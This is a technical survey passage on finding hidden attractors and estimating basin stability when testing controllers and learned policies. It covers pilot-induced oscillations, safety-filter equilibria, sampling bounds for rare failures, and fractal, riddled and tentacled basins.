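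Sometimes the initial guess is good enough without continuation. *Localization of hidden Chua attractors by the describing function method* (Kuznetsov et al., 2017) studies an electronic circuit with one saturating element, in which researchers had found only self-excited chaotic attractors until 2010. At one set of parameters, the circuit has a stable equilibrium at zero and two unstable equilibria, and trajectories that start near the unstable ones either go to zero or escape to infinity. The describing function gives ω = 2.0392, k = 0.2098 and an amplitude of 5.8576, which corresponds to the starting point (5.8576, 0.3694, −8.3686). A simulation of the full circuit from this point settles on a hidden chaotic attractor, and a simulation from its mirror image settles on a second one. The describing function predicted a periodic oscillation, but the attractors are chaotic, so the prediction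 was useful only for choosing a starting point.

### An aircraft with a rate-limited elevator

Andrievsky and colleagues apply the method to the X-15 research aircraft with a pilot in the loop. They study pilot-involved oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections make a pitching motion grow. Engineers commonly attribute these oscillations to the limited speed of the control surfaces, which adds delay to the pilot's commands.

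The loop has three parts. In the equations below, s stands for differentiation with respect to time, θ is the pitch angle, δ the elevator angle and u the pilot's command. The airframe obeys

θ = 3.48(s + 0.883)(s + 0.0292) / [(s + 0.3516)(s + 0.02845)(s² + 1.68s + 5.29)] · δ

The pilot tries to hold θ at zero, with a gain of 1.8 and a delay of 0.2 seconds:

u = −1.8 · (0.6s + 1)/(0.2s + 1) · e^(−0.2s) · θ

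The elevator follows the command through an actuator with a speed limit of 15 degrees per second:

δ̇ = v, v = sat(σ), σ̇ = 2500(u − δ) − 60v − 100(σ − v)

Andrievsky and colleagues replace the delay with the fraction (10 − s)/(10 + s) to keep the state finite-dimensional. The whole loop then has eight state variables and one nonlinearity, the saturation.

Rest is the only equilibrium. At any equilibrium the elevator is still, so v = 0 and the pilot command u equals the elevator angle δ. But a constant angle δ eventually produces a command of about −3.05δ, which equals δ only if δ = 0. Rest is also stable, so the standard procedure reveals no problem with this loop.

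The describing function predicts two oscillations, one at each edge of the range of saturation gains where the linear loop is unstable. With these parameters, the loop is stable at a gain of 1, unstable between about 0.75 and 0.04, and stable again below that. The gain falls as an oscillation gets larger, so at the edge near 0.75 a slightly smaller oscillation dies out and a slightly larger one grows. This oscillation is therefore unstable and separates recovery from failure. At the edge near 0.04, a slightly smaller oscillation grows and a slightly larger one shrinks, so that oscillation is stable. Its predicted period is about 2.5 seconds and its predicted pitch swing is roughly 6.5 degrees each way, with the elevator moving at its speed limit almost all the time.

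Continuation confirmed the stable cycle after ten iterations. A simulation started at 1.2 times the located state converged to the cycle, and one started at 0.4 times that state returned to rest. Andrievsky and colleagues suggest that an unstable cycle may separate the two outcomes, as the describing function predicts.

The result is sensitive to the pilot's gain. The combined transfer function printed in the paper has a leading constant of 10.428, which corresponds to a pilot gain of about 1. The stated gain of 1.8 would give 18.79. At a gain of 1 the describing function predicts no oscillation, so anyone who copies the printed formula may fail to reproduce the cycle. How the delay is modelled also matters because the rest state is only just stable. A rise of about 1% in the pilot's gain would destabilise it with the exact delay, compared with 6% when the fraction replaces the delay.

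A second example in the paper is an automatic controller that suppresses flutter, a self-sustaining vibration of a wing section in an airflow, by moving a flap on the trailing edge. Andrievsky and colleagues designed the controller with linear-quadratic optimisation, a standard technique that minimises a weighted sum of error and effort for a linear model. They then limited the flap to 5 degrees of travel and 500 degrees per second. The vibration dies out from an initial pitch of 7 degrees, but from 8 degrees the system settles onto a hidden attractor and the vibration never stops, even though the controller is optimal for the linear model.

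A cycle that the method locates may not be an attractor. The paper also gives a cycle for an aerodynamically unstable aircraft whose elevator has a speed limit. The linear loop becomes unstable as the gain falls and stays unstable as it falls further, so the cycle probably repels nearby trajectories. It would then mark the edge of the safe basin, and the aircraft would diverge beyond it.

### Evolutionary search and learned copies

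Cyranka, Church and Lessard found their pendulum orbits with evolutionary search, which doesn't require the system to have a linear part or an equilibrium. Zelinka applied it to hidden chaotic attractors in 2016. The search can find both hidden and self-excited attractors, but it may miss an attractor with a mild penalty or a basin that lies between the sampled starting points.

Researchers have also tried to learn hidden attractors from data. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, worked with a chaotic system called NE6:

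ẋ = y, ẏ = z, ż = −y − xz − yz − 0.75

NE6 has no equilibria, because an equilibrium would need y = z = 0, and then ż = −0.75. Its attractor is therefore hidden. Zaman and colleagues fed a recording of this attractor into a reservoir computer, a fixed network of oscillating units in which training adjusts only a linear readout. They then connected the readout back to the input, so the network ran on its own as a copy of NE6.

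The study compared three networks at the same 420 combinations of coupling and forcing strength. In the first, every unit influences every other. In the second, the units form a ring and influence only their neighbours. The third is a ring with one equation altered so that no equilibria can exist. Candidates in the table are chaotic copies for which the tests found no route from an equilibrium to the attractor. A match is a candidate that also had roughly the right rate of chaotic stretching and spent its time in roughly the right places.

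| Network | Failed short-term predictions | Hidden candidates | Candidates that match NE6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 223 | 33 | 1 |
| Ring | 75 | 86 | 14 |
| Ring without equilibria | 83 | 144 | 47 |

The first two networks often acquired equilibria that NE6 does not have. In some cases, trajectories that started near such an equilibrium reached the copied attractor, so it was self-excited in the copy although it is hidden in the original. Adding recordings of transients to the training data moved the equilibrium in the example tested but did not remove it.

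This method does not locate unknown attractors, because it needs a recording of the attractor. It does expose a problem with searching for failures in a learned simulator, which may reproduce the recorded motion accurately but still be wrong about which initial states lead to it. Data from an attractor contain little information about the states around it, so even a finding that initial states near the equilibria are safe needs checking in the original system.

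### Traps that safety filters create

Some unwanted attractors are much easier to find because they are equilibria. Safety filters provide good examples. A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine and changes the controller's action as little as possible to keep the state inside a permitted set. A common design uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. If f̃(x) is the motion under the original controller, the filter adds the smallest correction v that satisfies

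∇h(x)ᵀ(f̃(x) + g(x)v) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where g(x) describes how the correction affects the motion and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may approach the edge, but only ever more slowly.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, start from a controller that brings every state to the origin. They prove that a filter can add equilibria only on the edge of the permitted set, exactly where

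h(x) = 0 and f̃(x) = δ g(x)g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some δ < 0

If the filter weighs all corrections equally and corrections can act equally in every direction, the condition means that the original controller pushes straight out of the permitted set and the filter cancels the push completely.

One of their examples can be checked by hand. A point moves in the plane with velocity equal to its control input, and the original controller sets

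ẋ₁ = −5x₁ + 8x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ + 3x₂

The permitted set is a disc of radius √10 around (0, 2), so h = 10 − x₁² − (x₂ − 2)². At (3, 3), h is zero and the velocity, (9, 3), is −1.5 times the gradient of h, (−6, −2), so (3, 3) is an unwanted equilibrium. With α(h) = 50h, its eigenvalues are −50 across the edge and −2.6 along it. Both are negative, so the equilibrium is stable and nearby states get stuck there. A second unwanted equilibrium, near (3.161, 2.123), is a saddle, which attracts states in one direction and repels them in another.

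Without the filter, a state starting at (3, 3) would travel out to about (5.7, 3.5) and then return to the origin. The filter blocks that path. It keeps the state inside the permitted set, as guaranteed, but the task fails permanently.

Mestres and colleagues show that, in the plane, half of the unwanted equilibria are stable and half are saddles if the permitted set is bounded and connected and no equilibrium is degenerate. Around a single bounded obstacle in the plane, there is always one more saddle than there are stable points.

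In three dimensions, solving for equilibria is no longer enough, because the filtered loop can also have limit cycles. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a spherical obstacle of radius 1 around (2, 0, 0), where a limit cycle lies on the obstacle's surface. With their parameters, the cycle repels states along the surface. States on one side of it slide to a stable unwanted equilibrium at (3, 0, 0), directly behind the obstacle, while states on the other side go around the obstacle and continue to the origin. Solving the equilibrium equations finds the unwanted equilibrium but not the cycle that bounds its basin on the surface.

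Retuning a filter may only move the points where trajectories get stuck. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, study a related design that chooses each action by weighing effort against progress towards the goal. In one example, the goal is the only equilibrium inside the permitted set when the weight on progress is below about 0.152. However, the simulated trajectories stop at two points on the edge of the set at a weight of 0.1, and inside the set at weights of 1 and 10. They propose a modified design that removes the unwanted interior equilibria, but caution that limit cycles or other attractors may remain.

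The frictionless pendulum trap near θ = 2.73 surrounds a similar equilibrium, with the torque limit playing the role of the filter. A pendulum has zero speed at every equilibrium, so the condition is 15 sin θ + 3u(θ, 0) = 0, with u held between −2 and 2. A fine scan over θ alone would have found the trap without searching full rollouts. For a robot with many joints, the scan is much harder because it has to cover every joint angle and contact with the ground, but it can still leave out the speeds, which are all zero at equilibrium.

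### What carries over to neural policies

None of these works applies describing functions or continuation to a trained policy. The aircraft studies use a model of a human pilot and linear feedback, Chua's circuit has no separate controller, and the reservoir network copies a system instead of steering one. The case for using the method on neural policies therefore rests on reasoning, and the method only partly suits them.

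The first difficulty is splitting the loop into a linear part and one nonlinearity. A neural policy has a nonlinearity in every hidden unit, and the physics usually adds more, such as the pendulum's sin θ. The closest substitute for the linear part is the whole loop linearised at the goal, including both the network and the physics. Close to the goal, a torque limit is often the only strong nonlinearity left. The problem then resembles the aircraft's, and the describing function may give a useful first guess. Further from the goal, no single gain describes what the network does.

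The type of unit also affects what determines an oscillation's amplitude. A tanh unit saturates, so its gain falls as the oscillation grows, much as it does for the elevator. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the oscillation is centred on the unit's threshold, the unit's gain is one half at every amplitude, so the unit cannot by itself determine the amplitude, which must depend on something else, such as the network's biases, the physics or the torque limit.

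ReLU networks make equilibria easier to find. They divide the state space into regions, and within each region the action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. If the physics is linear too, finding the equilibria in a region means solving one set of linear equations and checking that the solution lies in the region. The number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network, so checking every region is practical only for small networks.

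Continuation looks more promising than the describing function because it does not need a linear starting point. It needs a system with a known attractor and a parameter that leads from there to the real loop. One option is a gain s that blends a simple controller with the policy:

u = (1 − s)u_simple + sπ(x)

Raising s from 0 to 1 follows an attractor of the simple controller into the policy's own loop.

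A search can also track the attractor while gradually changing the torque limit. For the flawed weak-motor pendulum, a high limit makes the circling fast and easy to find. Lowering the limit slows the circling until the pendulum's energy can no longer stay above 3mgl and the attractor disappears. If the real limit is higher than the value at which this happens, the circling persists in the real loop.

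A third way to locate hidden attractors is to track them through training. Copies of the network saved early in training, called early checkpoints, often fail so readily that a few random rollouts reveal their attractors. A tester could start each later checkpoint from the state where the previous one settled, and see which failures training removed and which it only made harder to reach. Where the policy changes too much between two checkpoints, averages of their weights could serve as intermediate checkpoints. Each checkpoint needs one long rollout, so even a hundred of them take far less computation than a large random test.

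All of these paths miss any attractor that first appears partway along and has no connection to the one being followed, so a path that ends in recovery does not prove that the policy has no hidden attractors.

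## Basin stability: measuring a basin by random sampling

Locating an attractor does not show how likely the loop is to end there. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) proposes measuring this likelihood with basin stability, the probability that a system returns to its desired attractor after a random disturbance, which need not be small. The usual alternative, linear stability analysis, measures only how fast a system recovers from very small disturbances. In a simple model of the Amazon rainforest, for example, the basin of the forested state shrinks as the climate gets drier, so a smaller amount of deforestation could turn the forest into savanna, but the linear recovery rate stays the same.

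In symbols, basin stability is

S = ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

where B is the basin of the desired attractor, 1_B(x) is 1 if x lies in B and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the density of the reference distribution over starting states. If ρ is uniform over some region, S is the share of the region's volume that lies in the basin.

For the flawed weak-motor pendulum, S depends on the range of starting speeds, even though the controller stays the same. The basin boundary at 3mgl corresponds to a starting speed of √(2(g/l)(3 + cos θ)). Suppose that all starting angles are equally likely, and so are all speeds up to some maximum in either direction. If the maximum is 2√(g/l), every start leads to the upright state and S is 100%. S falls to 61% if the maximum is 4√(g/l), and to 30% if it is 8√(g/l).

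### The estimate and its error

For most loops, the integral has to be estimated by simulation. The tester draws N starting states independently from ρ, runs the loop from each until it is clear where it settles, and counts the number M that return. The estimate of S is M/N.

Each run is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "returned" with probability S. One toss has variance S(1 − S), so the average of N independent tosses has a standard error of

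√(S(1 − S)/N)

With 500 runs, the standard error is at most about 0.022, and its formula does not include the number of state variables. Menck and colleagues could therefore apply the method to networks of 100 chaotic oscillators, which have 300 state variables. A grid would be infeasible for a system that large. Even ten variables with 21 values each give about 17 trillion cells. Datseris and Wagemakers (2021) point out in *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* that this is more than a typical desktop computer can store.

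High dimension still makes each run slower to simulate, and it can make S very sensitive to the choice of region. With 300 variables, making every range 10% wider multiplies the volume of the region by about 2.6 trillion. If the desired basin lay entirely inside the original region, S would fall by the same factor. The effect need not be this large in practice. Menck and colleagues also tried a smaller region and saw no qualitative difference in their results.

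### When failures are rare

An error of 0.022 is acceptable when S is around 0.6, but it is too large to tell whether a controller fails once in a thousand runs or once in a million. Menck and colleagues recommend choosing the region so that S is usually above one sixth, which keeps the error from 500 runs below a tenth of S. A tester measuring a small failure basin cannot follow this advice, because the conditions of use determine the reference distribution.

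Let p be the probability of the failure basin. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

If the tester estimates p by the share of runs that fail, the standard error relative to p is

√(p(1 − p)/N)/p ≈ 1/√(Np)

After N runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives

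p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The table works this out for p = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 runs.

| Rollouts | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,000% | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% | 0.001% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% | 0.00003% |

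If p is 10⁻⁵, a thousand runs will almost certainly all succeed, but that result shows only that p is probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times its true value. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁵ takes at least about 300,000 runs with no failures. A controller that fails at exactly that rate would pass this test 5% of the time, and one that is ten times safer would pass 74% of the time. If one failure is allowed, the test needs about 474,000 runs. Importance sampling and splitting can reduce these numbers by making failures more common in the sample and correcting the estimate afterwards.

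The standard error formula is misleading when no run fails, because it gives an error of zero at S = 1. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid for any number of runs and failures. The procedure is for buyers who can query a vendor's policy but cannot look inside it. The bound assumes independent runs, so the simulator resets completely before each run, which starts from a newly drawn state with new sensor and motor noise. The buyer repeats the test at many noise levels and accepts the policy only at those where the bound is below a chosen limit. A buyer who tests 50 noise levels separately, each with 90% confidence, should expect up to about five of the bounds to be too low.

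It is harder to run many independent trials on physical robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives an upper bound on the failure probability of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. It also warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation. In the worst case, where all the trials in a session always have the same outcome, 50 trials run in five sessions would count as only five, and the bound would be 45%.

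### Deciding where a run ended

All of this assumes that the tester classifies the outcome of every run correctly. A fall is easy to recognise, but a motion that continues up to the time limit could be a harmful cycle, a harmless wobble or a slow recovery.

One method is to describe each run by a few features, such as the mean and standard deviation of each variable after an initial stretch, and treat each group of runs with similar features as an attractor. This works even in very large systems, but the analyst has to guess which features will separate the attractors. For the flawed pendulum, the average absolute speed separates standing from circling but does not distinguish the two directions of circling, while the average signed speed separates all three attractors.

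Datseris and Wagemakers instead identify an attractor by its location. Their program divides a box in state space into cells and marks each cell that a trajectory enters. A trajectory on an attractor keeps returning to cells it has already visited, so the program records a new attractor after 100 consecutive steps in marked cells. It then follows the trajectory further to find the rest of the attractor's cells. Later runs take less time, because the program assigns a run to a known attractor after a couple of consecutive steps in that attractor's cells. It counts a run as lost after 20 steps outside the box. These numbers are defaults, and the analyst may have to raise them for chaotic attractors.

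The cells must be small enough to distinguish nearby attractors. In a three-variable model by Lorenz, two attractors are so close together that the program merges them if the grid has fewer than 100 points per dimension. Datseris, Rossi and Wagemakers (2023), in *Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems*, reduced the program's memory use by storing only the cells that trajectories visit. Memory use now depends mainly on the dimension of the attractor, which is one for a limit cycle, however many variables the system has.

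The same paper warns that slow transients can cause errors in both methods. For example, under the pendulum formula tuned by CMA-ES, small deviations from the unstable hanging state grow by 15% per step, or by a factor of roughly 1.2 million over 100 steps. A start less than a ten-millionth of a cell's width from hanging could therefore still be in the same cell after 100 steps, and the program would record an attractor that does not exist. Random starts practically never land that close, but a regular grid of starts might include the hanging state itself.

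Stopping too early causes the opposite mistake, which a tester can check for by continuing the doubtful runs for twice as long. Rounding can also push a run that starts near a basin boundary into the wrong basin. To check for this, Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* repeating the estimate at lower numerical precision. If the result changes by less than the sampling error, rounding is not a concern. In their tests, rounding became a concern only for riddled basins, where every point of one basin has pieces of another arbitrarily close by.

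### Following basins as conditions change

Testers usually want to know basin stability for a range of conditions, such as different payloads or levels of friction. *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis* (Datseris, Morr and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that reuses the attractors found under one condition when sampling the next, instead of starting from scratch. It finds the attractors at one parameter value, changes the parameter slightly, and starts new runs both from points on the old attractors and from random states. It then matches the new attractors to the old ones, by default according to the distance between their centres, and records the share of random starts that reach each new attractor.

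The procedure can still miss a small basin. With n random starts, the chance of finding an attractor whose basin has probability f is 1 − (1 − f)^n, which is under 10% for f = 0.001 and n = 100. If the basin kept that size across a sweep of 100 parameter values, with 100 new starts at each, the sweep would almost certainly find the attractor at some value and could follow it from there. A sweep in the opposite direction would then follow it through the earlier values.

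One example in the 2026 paper uses trained echo state networks, a kind of reservoir computer. The networks had to remember the last non-zero value of each of two signals, which gives four possible memories. The researchers trained a network at each value of a setting that governs its internal dynamics, and followed the attractors from one network to the next. The error was lowest where there were exactly four attractors, all rest points, with basins that were similar in size and neither too easy nor too hard to leave. This is encouraging for tracking attractors through the checkpoints of a policy, though successive checkpoints may differ more than these networks did.

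*Bayesian Basin Tracking* (Haerter, Wagemakers and colleagues, 2026) also reuses the counts. The program begins with a large sample and adds half a count to each outcome, so that none has probability zero. At the next parameter value, it multiplies the old counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.7, and draws a small new sample. It then checks whether the old counts predict the new results better than assuming nothing is known. If they do, the program adds the new results to them. Otherwise, it discards the old counts and takes another large sample.

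They tested the method on 100 coupled oscillators like those of Menck and colleagues, with 20 runs in a small sample and 200 in a large one. The program resampled at about 8% of the parameter values and reduced the number of runs by a factor of 5.75 compared with using 200 at every value. The root-mean-square difference between its estimates and those of ordinary sampling was about 0.043. The number of runs fell by a factor of 8.15 on a simple two-variable map and 5.2 on a driven oscillator.

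An error of four percentage points is fine for a basin that fills between 30% and 100% of the region, as the synchronised state's basin did in the plotted example. The method is of little use for rare failures. A new failure basin with a probability of 1% would show up in a sample of 20 only 18% of the time. If all 200 initial runs succeeded, the program would estimate the other outcome's probability as 0.5/201, or 0.25%, which comes entirely from the half count.

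Haerter and colleagues also found higher basin stability than the 2013 study, and they note that the earlier paper does not fully describe its numerical integration. Their comparison does not establish whether integration explains the difference, because they also report a different value for one of the oscillator's parameters (9 instead of 7) and drew their initial states from a different region.

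### Safe on the way back

Basin stability ignores what happens before a run settles. Survivability, the measure from the carbon-cycle example, covers exactly that. With X⁺ as the permitted region, it is

σ(t) = the probability that x(t′) is in X⁺ at every time t′ from 0 to t

Sampling works just as well for σ(t), with the same standard error, and is simpler because the tester does not have to identify attractors and can stop a run as soon as it leaves the region. One set of runs gives the curve for all times up to t. In the carbon model, Hellmann and colleagues found that basin stability stayed at its maximum as long as there was only one attractor, while survivability fell as people took more carbon from the land.

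Basin stability can be higher or lower than survivability. A run that leaves the region and comes back counts only towards basin stability, while one that settles into a wrong but permitted motion counts only towards survivability. Comparing the two measures can therefore reveal unknown attractors. Nitzbon, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability*, measured both on 50 model power grids with 100 nodes each, using 200 random disturbances per node. By combining the results, they discovered states in which a single generator or consumer keeps running at the wrong frequency. With 200 disturbances per node, a failure that never appeared at a node could still have a probability of up to about 1.5% there.

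A controller usually has to both return to its goal and stay within limits on the way. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) combines the two requirements in one probability. GS and colleagues do much the same for policies by counting a run as failed if it misses the goal or exceeds its safety budget. If missing the goal didn't count as failure, a policy could get a perfect safety record by ending every run immediately.

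### One disturbance after another

Basin stability describes a single disturbance, but a robot in use meets many. If each one independently leaves the system in its basin with probability S, the system is still there after n disturbances with probability Sⁿ. With a basin stability of 99%, it has only about a 37% chance of staying in its basin through 100 disturbances. For a 99% chance, it would need a basin stability of 99.99%.

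The calculation is valid only if the system recovers between disturbances. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) describes a damped, driven pendulum that no disturbance pushes out of its basin on its own, so its basin stability is 100%. When the same disturbances arrive in quick succession, their effects add up and push the pendulum out.

To find out how much time is enough, they define finite-time basin stability, S(T), as the probability that the system returns to a small zone around the attractor within time T. The zone is small enough that a disturbance there has nearly the same chances as one that hits exactly at the attractor, with a difference of at most ε. As T grows, S(T) rises towards S. The independence time is the T at which it comes within a chosen margin δ. If disturbances are always further apart than this, the probability of staying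 in the basin through n of them is at least

(S − δ − ε)ⁿ

For larger disturbances to the same pendulum, 20,000 runs gave S = 0.9874. Small deviations die away as e^(−0.05t), and the independence time was about 60 time units for ε = 0.1 and about 100 for ε = 0.01. With disturbances about 100 time units apart, the formula guarantees only a 10% chance of surviving 100 of them, whereas 0.9874¹⁰⁰ is 28%. The survival rate per disturbance in simulations was close to 0.9874, so the guarantee is conservative. The theory so far covers only attractors that are rest points, so it would apply to a standing robot but not yet to a walking one, because a gait is a cycle.

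### What the tester has to choose

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained a small network to balance a pendulum on a cart and estimated the region of attraction by random sampling. Their set-up shows how much a tester has to decide before the first run.

The tester has to decide which closed loop to test. During training, Xu and Tran's policy drew the motor voltage at random from a normal distribution, but on the laboratory rig it always gave the mean, so tests with random voltages would measure a different system. The choice of physics model matters at least as much. A controller trained on a simplified linear model failed in the physical experiments. More simulated runs would not have revealed this, because the controller balanced the pendulum in simulation even when the simulator used a more detailed model.

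The basin stability score depends on the reference distribution, so it can fall without the policy getting worse. In training, each of the four state variables started between −0.08 and 0.08. If a tester doubled every range, the region would be 16 times as large, and only one start in 16 would fall within the training ranges.

The tester also has to define success. Xu and Tran ended a training run when the cart was more than 0.2 metres from the centre or the pendulum more than 0.2 radians from upright. When the linearly trained controller ran on the detailed model, it stabilised the pendulum but the cart swung past the 0.2-metre limit. That run counts as a success for basin stability but a failure for survivability. The tolerance around the goal can matter just as much. In the proved orbits of the deep cart-pole network, the pole rocks within 3.5 degrees of upright, so those orbits would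 pass with a tolerance of 5 degrees and fail with one of 1 degree.

A longer run can only raise finite-time basin stability, because the system has more time to return, and can only lower survivability, because the system has more time to leave the permitted region. Sampling error aside, a test that stops early therefore underestimates how often the system eventually returns and overestimates how often it stays in the permitted region.

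The number of runs needed depends on how the machine will be used. If a robot will meet 1,000 well-separated disturbances and its owner accepts a 1% chance that any of them ends in failure, the probability of failure per disturbance must be at most about 10⁻⁵. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a single failure. A fast simulator can do this, but a physical robot that takes a minute per trial would have to run continuously for about seven months.

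## The shapes and boundaries of basins

Basin stability measures how likely a system is to return after a disturbance, but not how close a typical safe state lies to failure. Suppose the state space is a unit square and failures fill 1% of it. Under one controller, they form one 0.1 by 0.1 block. Under another, they form 100 parallel strips, each 0.0001 wide and as tall as the square, at intervals of 0.01. Random sampling gives both controllers a basin stability of 99%. But a push that shifts the state by up to 0.001 can turn success into failure for about 0.04% of starts under the first controller and 20% under the second.

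### Fractal boundaries

Those strips at least have clean edges. Many basin boundaries are fractal, with finer folds at every magnification. If a tester knows each starting state only to within an error ε, the outcome is uncertain for every start closer than ε to the boundary. Schultz and colleagues describe how the share of such starts, f(ε), depends on the error:

f(ε) ∝ ε^α

The power α, called the uncertainty exponent, equals the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the boundary. In a plane, a smooth boundary has dimension 1, so α is 1 and halving the error halves the uncertain share. A fractal boundary in a plane has a dimension between 1 and 2, so α is less than 1.

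If α = 0.1 and an error of 0.01 leaves 30% of starts uncertain, measuring ten times more precisely reduces that share only to 24%, because 10^0.1 is about 1.26. Reducing it to 3% would require an error ten billion times smaller, compared with ten times smaller if the boundary were smooth.

Schultz and colleagues tested how such a boundary affects sampling, using a damped pendulum with a periodic push:

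φ̈ = 1.75 cos t − 0.1φ̇ − sin φ

The pendulum has four main attractors. In two of them it keeps turning over, in opposite directions, and in the other two it swings back and forth. If the two swinging basins are counted as one, the boundaries have the Wada property, meaning that any point on the edge of one basin is also on the edge of at least two others. When Schultz and colleagues simulated the same 50 starts with different numbers of digits of precision, some ended at different attractors. Yet the basin stability estimates from 1,000 starts mostly stayed within one standard error of the estimate computed with the most digits. Rounding errors probably push runs across the boundary in both directions, so their effects on the estimate largely cancel out. A tester can therefore trust the overall failure rate of such a system, but not a map that labels individual starts near the boundary as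 safe.

### Riddled and intermingled basins

A basin is riddled if every disc around any of its points, however small, contains a positive area outside the basin. No start in a riddled basin has any safety margin. Basins are intermingled if every region that contains a positive area of one also contains a positive area of each of the others.

Schultz and colleagues' example has three intermingled basins. It is a map of the complex plane:

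z → z² − (1 + 1.02871376822i)z̄

where z̄ is the complex conjugate of z. Here sampling itself became unreliable. The estimated basin shares differed by up to 50% from the most precise result, and the differences showed no pattern as the precision changed. In a smaller region that contained no attractor, they reached about 20%. Only close to one of the attractors, where its own basin fills almost all of the area, did the estimates nearly stay within one standard error.

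Researchers have found signs of riddled basins in coupled systems with time delays and in an experiment on laser-cooled ions. No one seems to have reported a case under a trained policy.

### A walker with a sliver of a basin

Thin basins occur in robotics. A passive walker is a pair of legs that walks down a gentle slope without a motor or controller. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest model, which has two straight legs, a frictionless hip and nearly all its mass at the hip. Just after a foot lands, the angle and speed of the standing leg determine the model's whole state. The basin is a thin V in the plane of these two numbers, with fractal-like slits.

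The basin is thin because the standing leg is an inverted pendulum that has to pass over the top during each step. It falls back if it moves too slowly, and if it moves too fast, it passes over before the other leg has swung far enough forward to catch the fall. The states that avoid both failures form a narrow band. One edge of this band almost coincides with the stable manifold of the upright position, which is the set of states from which the leg would rise to the top and stop there.

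Obayashi and colleagues explain the band by running time backwards. Near the top, part of any deviation grows as e^t, with time in units of √(l/g), or about 0.32 seconds for a one-metre leg. Backwards in time, that part shrinks by a factor of e per unit, so tracing all the states in which the foot lands properly back to the start of the step squeezes them against the stable manifold. This gives the set of starting states that lead to at least one step. Tracing that set back through another step gives the states that lead to at least two, and this smaller set already has the V shape. Tracing back through further steps adds the slits.

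The walker's basin keeps roughly the same shape as the slope increases from 0.011 radians (0.6 degrees) to 0.019, even though the gait changes. At 0.011 the walker settles into a gait that repeats every step. The gait repeats every two steps at 0.016 and every four at 0.0178, and it is chaotic at 0.019. On steeper slopes the attractor disappears.

This walker has no controller, and its mechanics alone can correct only small errors. Any upright walker has the same kind of unstable point, but a policy can widen the basin by placing the feet well. In Heim and Spröwitz's running model, choosing a new landing angle at each hop had this effect.

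### Volume in many dimensions

Obayashi and colleagues could draw the walker's basin because it has only two dimensions. Intuition from such pictures fails in larger systems. Take a ball of radius 0.5 inside a cube with sides of length 1, so that it touches every face. Its volume in n dimensions is

V = π^(n/2) · 0.5^n / Γ(n/2 + 1)

where Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k. The ball fills 79% of the cube in 2 dimensions, 0.25% in 10, and about 2.5 parts in 100 million in 20. Nearly all of the volume is in the corners, which are √n/2 from the centre, or about 2.2 in 20 dimensions.

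Engineers often measure robustness by pushing a system harder and harder until it fails. When the state space has many dimensions, the size below which the system survives every push may be almost useless for estimating the probability that it returns from a random state.

### Basins with tentacles

Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, showed how wrong such local measurements can be. They studied a ring of n identical oscillators, each drawn towards the phases of its two neighbours:

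θ̇ᵢ = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

The attractors in a ring of n oscillators are twisted states, in which the phases make q full turns around the ring. These states are stable when |q| is below n/4, so a ring of 83 oscillators has 41 stable twisted states.

Two earlier studies disagreed about how basin size depends on q. One sampled random starts and found that size falls off as e^(−kq²). The other measured the distance from each attractor to the boundary, treated the basin as a box of that size, and found e^(−4|q|). Zhang and Strogatz confirmed the first result with up to ten million random starts. They also moved the state away from each attractor in 1,000 random directions until it left the basin. The exit distances were so similar that the basins looked like compact boxes, but almost all of the random starts that reached an attractor began much farther away. Boxes based on the exit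 distances would cover at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, even though a box of that volume spans about 39% of the range of every phase.

Most of each basin lies in long tentacles outside the central region, or head. As a push in a fixed direction gets larger, it may move the system out of its basin and then, at a larger size, back into it.

Zhang and Strogatz argue that basins with tentacles should be common. If every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the state space in each direction, filling 83 dimensions would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵. Unless the number of attractors grows exponentially with the dimension, some basins must extend further. For a robot that either recovers or falls, though, the good basin might fill everything except one compact failure region, which would satisfy the argument without any tentacles. Zhang and Strogatz allow for this when they discuss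 basins that stretch continuously across state space.

Groisman (2026), in *The Tentacles Landscape*, proved the tentacled picture for a similar ring. The proof replaces the sine with a function that keeps increasing as the phase difference goes from −π to π. If a difference between neighbours reaches π, the equations can only push it back, so no difference ever jumps from π to −π. The number of turns around the ring therefore never changes, and the outcome of a run can be read off its starting state by counting turns. For random phases, that count is a rounded sum of independent random numbers, so its distribution approaches a bell curve. The share of the state space in the basin with q turns is

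√(6/(πn)) · e^(−6q²/n)

to a good approximation for large n.

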